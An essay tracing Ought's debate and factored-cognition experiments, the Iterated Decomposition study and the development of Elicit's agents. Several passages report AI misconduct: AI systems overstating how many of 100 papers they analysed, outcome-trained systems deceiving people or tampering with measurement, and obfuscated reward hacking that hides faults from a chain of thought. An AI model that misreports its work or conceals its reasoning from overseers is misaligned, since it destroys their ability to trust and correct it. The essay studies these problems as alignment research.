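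Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI had similar trouble in the second half of 2019. *Writeup* describes debates in which an honest and a dishonest debater tried to convince a judge. They too tried texts that the judge could see only in limited quotations, before settling on physics puzzles. Free-form debates did not work reliably even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them, because dishonest debaters evaded questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their case. The researchers then limited each round to one narrow claim. But it is hard to be precise about an unfamiliar concept in 250 characters, and dishonest debaters could say afterwards that they had meant whatever suited them. So the researchers let debaters question copies of their opponent who could not communicate with each other, so that a vague argument would lead to inconsistent answers.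 In practice, two-person teams could stand in for the copies. This seemed to help with ambiguity, but the researchers had no solution yet for arguments so large that the honest debater knows there is a flaw but can't find it.

### What the film study left open

The main promise of factored evaluation is that deeper trees let judges settle harder questions. Ought hoped that trees of depth 5 would eventually let people check claims about whole collections of books. The study could not test this, because its trees stopped at depth 2 and its texts were single reviews. It also did not establish that depth 2 is better than depth 1. Judges classified 34 of 49 claims correctly at depth 2 and 33 of 51 at depth 1, and some judges at depth 2 had been allowed to read more text.

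The claims were also a favourable selection. Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose wrote them, with instructions to choose claims that suited trees of depth 2. The same person wrote each claim and the argument for it. Because the experts did all the splitting, the study left out the task of working out what to ask, which had given players so much trouble in the reading game.

Later experiments suggest that splitting was not the only difficulty. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), judges had 90 seconds with a passage, plus arguments for the competing answers and supporting excerpts, but the arguments did not help them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added counter-arguments and again found no gain in accuracy, although the arguments for correct answers were better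 on average than those for wrong ones. The arguments did make judges more careful in one respect, since judges with a strong incentive to abstain when unsure gave the fewest wrong answers if they had read arguments. All these judges saw both sides' arguments together, so the failure can't be due to dividing an argument among people. By the time of the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, researchers had found that debate can make human supervisors more accurate, but had yet to show that it can train more accurate models.

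Ought never worked out what had gone wrong. In Ought's *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in August 2022, its staff recalled that choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. When an experiment failed, they could not tell whether the mechanism didn't work or a simpler task would have tested it more fairly. The film study was the last experiment with human participants on Ought's *Factored Cognition* page. The next entries, from September 2022, are tools for writing programs that combine calls to language models.

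## How did the idea lead to Elicit, and what remains of it there?

While people were still playing the reading game, Ought was trying to get language models to split questions. It wanted to keep the human experiments close to what machine learning would later need. In 2019, Ought trained GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, on questions such as which of the schools that Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last. The system split each question into sub-questions, looked up the answers on Google and combined them. It correctly answered about 30% of the questions in the dataset, Complex Web Questions.

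Ought also trained GPT-2 to split numerical estimates into steps. For example, one can estimate the number of cells in a very small frog by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. The model's steps exactly matched people's 15% of the time. Exact matching is a harsh test, since there is often more than one sensible way to split an estimate. Ought also found that GPT-2 learned from the examples only if they were in a rigid format. It called the results weak evidence that training models to split questions might be promising.

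After the experiments with people ended, Ought built Elicit for forecasters. In October 2020, it described Elicit as a tool for building probability distributions and tracking beliefs over time, which would later automate more of the forecaster's thinking (Ought, 2020). But OpenAI had released GPT-3 that June, which was much more capable than earlier language models, and by December Ought was looking for people to test a research assistant based on it. Users could define an "action" with a few examples, and Elicit would apply it to thousands of publications. One action in Ought's *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* split a vague query into more concrete sub-questions.

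Jungwon Byun, who joined Ought in 2019 and later co-founded Elicit, explained the change in a 2024 Latent Space interview, *Supervise the Process of AI Research*. Forecasters had more trouble with the research behind their probabilities than with the probabilities themselves, and most people who signed up for the assistant wanted help with literature reviews. Byun found that prospect frightening, but Stuhlmüller built a prototype in a weekend. When it was asked a question such as how creatine affects cognition, the claims it returned, and the papers they came from, were often irrelevant. The team put printed examples on the wall to shame themselves into improving it.

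By 2022, according to Byun and Stuhlmüller, Elicit used separate models to search, summarise, classify and extract information, and combined these steps into a literature review. The developers had decided how to split the work. In 2021 they had also tried something closer to a tree of workspaces, in which users could have GPT-3 suggest research questions and then split each one further. Byun recalled that it was overwhelming and didn't work.

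### Leaving experiments for a product

Having a product made it easier to choose tasks, which had been very difficult in the human experiments. Knowing what Elicit's users needed helped Ought judge which research was likely to be useful. In August 2022, Ought added that alignment research must eventually work in practice, and that it preferred to develop theory and practice together. It also hoped that other developers would copy Elicit's approach because it worked well, whether or not they cared about safety. Byun later said that published research helps people only if somebody else builds it into a product, so it was more direct for Ought to build one itself.

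Stuhlmüller saw a lot of continuity between Ought's experiments and Elicit. If the models had existed in 2017, he said, Ought could have run the same experiments on them instead of on people. I think this understates the change. The reading game tested whether judges could withstand a malicious expert. Elicit has no such expert, and researchers may find it useful even if it would fail against one.

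Ought's staff saw a related risk that the best way to improve a product would be to use a larger model, which would teach them nothing about splitting up reasoning. They expected such choices to be harder to get right in a for-profit company.

Thirteen months later, Elicit became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits itself to a public purpose. Ought sold it the intellectual property, and most of the staff moved across (Ought 2023). Ought's board, made up of Christiano, Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt, decided on the sale because it wanted Elicit to be able to raise money and grow. The board said that its members had no conflicts of interest in the new company and had used an independent valuation. Ought kept a stake in Elicit, which raised $9 million and reported more than 200,000 users a month, up from about 10,000 in August 2022. Ought planned to do very little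 for the next few years, but might resume its work if Elicit makes money for its investors.

### Process and outcomes

The principle behind Elicit comes from Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which Stuhlmüller and Byun wrote in April 2022. It places machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers train the whole system on its final results without specifying how to reach them. At the other, they build the system from steps that people can understand, and they supervise each step.

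An outcome-based system for advising a business on hiring and new products learns which decisions led to high returns. A process-based system learns from decisions that a human supervisor, with help from AI tools, considered good before anyone knew how they would turn out. People often rely on process too. Engineers had no earlier launches of the James Webb Space Telescope to learn from, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

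Stuhlmüller and Byun gave two reasons for preferring process. It lets machine learning help with questions whose outcomes come too late to learn from, such as what a policy will do over 30 years. It also avoids training powerful systems to get high scores on a flawed measure, which they might eventually do by deceiving people or tampering with the measurement.

All this requires factored cognition, which means splitting a long task into short ones that make sense by themselves. In a literature review, someone may need to know whether a study was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who received the treatment. One sub-question is whether the participants knew. To answer that, one can ask whether there was a placebo, and eventually whether a particular paragraph mentions one. A small model can answer that last question, and a person can check the answer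 in seconds.

This also partly reversed Ought's earlier position. In 2019, it was willing to use systems trained end to end (on final results alone) as long as it could evaluate their answers. By 2022, it wanted to limit such training. Factored evaluation treats the expert as a black box. Ought didn't expect process supervision to eliminate black boxes, but it wanted to keep them small because it thought that small models with narrow tasks would leave less room for hidden knowledge.

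Stuhlmüller and Byun admitted that the history of machine learning counted against their approach, since systems trained end to end had replaced more structured ones in vision and language. Training on a final score tends to improve that score, but it also changes what a system's parts do until nobody can interpret them separately. The two suggested that an advanced process-based system could prevent this by rejecting changes that blur the roles of its parts. A reader asked why anyone would build in such a rule when there is strong pressure to optimise for results. I don't see a good answer in the essay, where Stuhlmüller and Byun also concede that this defence works only within individual systems.

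Ivan Vendrov raised another objection, doubting that complex process-based systems are easier to make safe. He thought he could often predict the failures of a system trained for a known outcome better than those of thousands of lines of human-written code. People might therefore make better use of their limited supervision time by specifying the outcome. He is right that understanding every step doesn't guarantee understanding the whole. But his alternative requires an outcome that someone can specify and measure, and open-ended work lacks one.

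### Finding the step that fails

Ought's main test of process supervision with models came in January 2023. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) began with a simple split of the task and ran it on papers for which they already had the right answers. When an answer was wrong, they opened a record of all the calls to the model and looked for the step that had failed. They then split that step further, or gave the model more context or better examples, and reran everything. They built a program called ICE (Interactive Composition Explorer) to make the records readable.

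They started from the method Elicit was using at the time, which picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and had a version of GPT-3 answer from it. The three tasks were to identify and describe placebos in clinical trials, to extract who took part in which arm of a trial and how well they kept to the treatment, and to answer questions about research on language processing. The main results, on papers held back for testing, were:

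| Task | Answers tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| How well did participants keep to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The placebo task shows how the search for errors worked. All 14 trials that the original method misclassified had used a placebo, and each time the method had missed the passage that showed this most clearly. Reppert and colleagues tried two remedies together. The first followed their own reasoning as readers: list the groups in the trial, ask whether any received a placebo, and ask whether participants could tell which group they were in. The second asked the model about each paragraph separately and combined the answers.

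Almost all of the improvement came from asking about every paragraph. Splitting the task to imitate human reasoning added very little, because whenever the model found a possible placebo group, it also answered that participants might have been able to tell. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" reached 94% without a language model, but it got only 10% of the placebo descriptions right.

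On keeping to the treatment, 80% of the original errors were answers that the paper did not mention it when it did. Here too, the method had picked the wrong paragraph. The researchers' solution was to measure how plausible the model found the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt" after reading each paragraph. If the sentence has t tokens x₁ to xₜ, the score is

exp((1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

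which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens. With three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the score is about 0.87. At 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 it is about 0.29, which suggests that the paragraph does contain an answer. This raised the share of relevant paragraphs found from 9% to 76%, and accuracy from 53% to 61%. The rest of the gain came from showing the model examples of experts' answers, which involved no further splitting.

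The same method then worked on the language-processing papers, although the researchers had not designed it for them. This is the best evidence that the method is general, but the tests were small. The improvement from 25% to 65% on the placebo descriptions amounts to eight more correct answers.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers always knew the right answer. They could find the failing step because they knew something had failed, but someone asking an open-ended question usually doesn't know that. So the study shows that visible steps help developers repair a system, but not that they help users notice when it needs repair. People also designed almost all the splits.

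Much of the benefit also depended on the models' weaknesses. Reppert and colleagues found that splitting the task mostly helped the model use a long text. When they put the paper into the prompt instead, the model was only 69% accurate at identifying whether there was a placebo. Later models could read much longer texts, and by 2024 Byun said this had moved Elicit's focus from breaking down tasks to breaking down their evaluation. If a model reads a whole paper, nobody knows which passage its answer came from. Stuhlmüller suggested deleting a passage and asking again to see whether the answer changes, but this is expensive, and he hoped for a better method.

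### Elicit's agents

Reppert and colleagues had warned that outcome-based training would "eventually crush" process supervision on performance unless process supervision got better infrastructure. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, have since advanced very fast and become extremely good at mathematics and programming. Developers train them largely on whether their final answers are right, and their success is the strongest evidence against Ought's bet. Process-based systems have lost the lead they still had in 2022, which was partly due to the weakness of the models at the time.

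In spring 2025, Elicit also began to replace its fixed sequence of searching, screening and extracting with agents that can plan their own research. Stuhlmüller and Byun discussed the result in June 2026 in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*. Stuhlmüller described asking Claude, ChatGPT and Elicit to analyse about 100 papers on the toxicity of a type of cancer drug. When he asked how many papers they had actually analysed, the typical answer was that they had not analysed 100. Someone who read only the finished report would not have noticed. He blamed training that rewards the output regardless of how the model produced it. He offered this as an anecdote and gave no counts for the three systems, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

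Elicit's remedy is a small programming language in which the agent writes a workflow, for example to screen all the papers and then extract data from each one that passes. Elicit runs the workflow as written, with other agents doing the steps. Byun said that paper number 9,999 gets the same treatment as number 5. In the terms of factored cognition, a model now writes the program, and ordinary software makes sure that every step runs.

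The guarantee covers which steps run, but each step can still go wrong. If an agent extracts data correctly from 95% of papers, it will get 500 wrong in a workflow over 10,000 papers. The workflow also can't screen papers that the search missed.

An independent test suggests that this last problem is serious. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses Using Four Case Studies*, tested the Review mode of Elicit Pro, a paid version, against four existing reviews. Elicit found on average 39.5% of the studies included in the reviews (ranging from 25.5% to 69.2%), while the reviews' original searches had found 94.5%. However, 41.8% of what Elicit returned was relevant, compared with 7.55% for the original searches, and it found some relevant studies that they had missed. The comparison somewhat favours the original searches, because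 they largely determined which studies the reviews could include. Even allowing for this, Elicit missed too many studies to be the only search for a systematic review, though it may be a good way to start one. The result applies to the version tested, and Elicit has kept changing.

Stuhlmüller recalled an internal comparison at Elicit in which Claude Opus 4.5 extracted data more accurately than Gemini 3 Pro, while Gemini was at least about five percentage points better on the share of claims that the evidence directly supported. Elicit chooses the models for its users because of such differences, but the comparison gives little indication of how often Elicit itself is right.

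### Checking the reasoning

Stuhlmüller once presented process supervision as the obvious answer, but now considers it an open question how much of the solution lies in checking the process and how much in checking outputs. He joked that "when we were young and naive" Ought had thought it better to know that a result was right for the right reasons. He still sees much in favour of that view.

His best argument for process concerns questions to which the answer is no. If someone asks whether any paper refutes a claim, and one does, a model can prove it by producing the paper. If none does, the model can only show that it searched in a way that would have found one. This also makes Elicit's missed studies more worrying, since an incomplete search proves little.

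He would like outputs to come with what he calls certificates of reasoning, which would let people check a conclusion without watching the model reach it. Formal proofs do this in mathematics. In less exact fields, a certificate might show which sources the model used and how the conclusion would change if an input were different. He thought hardly anyone had developed such certificates. Byun had learned from ICE that checking a large computation step by step is inefficient, and also favoured tests of consistency and sensitivity.

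Supervising process can backfire if developers penalise a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, because the model may learn to stop mentioning a fault while still committing it. Nathan Labenz raised this problem when he interviewed Stuhlmüller and Byun for The Cognitive Revolution, citing a paper on obfuscated reward hacking. He said developers would then be doubly worse off, because the bad behaviour might continue and they could no longer see the model thinking about it. He wondered whether they could leave the chain of thought alone and reward only a systematic account of the reasoning in the final answer.

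Elicit's workflows avoid this trap because they control what runs and don't reward a model for describing its thoughts in a certain way. Stuhlmüller was unsure how far to trust a model's chain of thought, and he also distinguished it from the model's tool calls. If the record shows that a model never opened a paper's methods section, its judgment of the methods can't be based on that section. But the record can't show that a model used what it opened. If developers rewarded models for opening the methods section, I expect models would learn to open it whether or not they needed it. Reppert and colleagues had suggested a stricter arrangement, in which one call writes out the reasoning and another must answer from that reasoning alone, so that the written reasoning has to play a part in the answer.

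The hardest cases are tasks such as planning a company's strategy, for which Stuhlmüller found the models "surprisingly useless" even when they could read his email and messages. He thought they lacked a coherent picture of the situation and were too easily swayed. A model might put the chance that a clinical trial fails at 30%, then change the estimate when someone mentions an average failure rate it should already have considered.

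Elicit is therefore working on what Stuhlmüller calls world models, explicit records of what is known that an AI model can update and a person can inspect. He had used Elicit to research a friend's cancer and still had about 5,000 papers after filtering, too many for a model to reason about coherently at once. A world model of such a disease might trace how a drug acts, step by step, while a world model of a company might be a spreadsheet. It should give consistent answers about what will happen, what a different treatment would do, and what would have happened without it. He said that Elicit had not solved this, and in particular that different kinds of record are hard to keep consistent with each other.

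He was also more modest about breaking down hard judgments than in 2019, when he had wanted small comparisons to provide a score that experts could safely maximise. In 2026 he thought that using partial checks as a training reward would be "pretty rough", because a model would optimise against whatever they missed. Elicit mostly uses models that other companies have trained, so it can use checks that catch only some mistakes, such as testing whether a model's claims are consistent or whether splitting a question differently leads to the same conclusion. He thought such checks were fairly tractable. Reducing something like company strategy entirely to parts that a machine can verify seemed to him much harder, though he did not rule it out.
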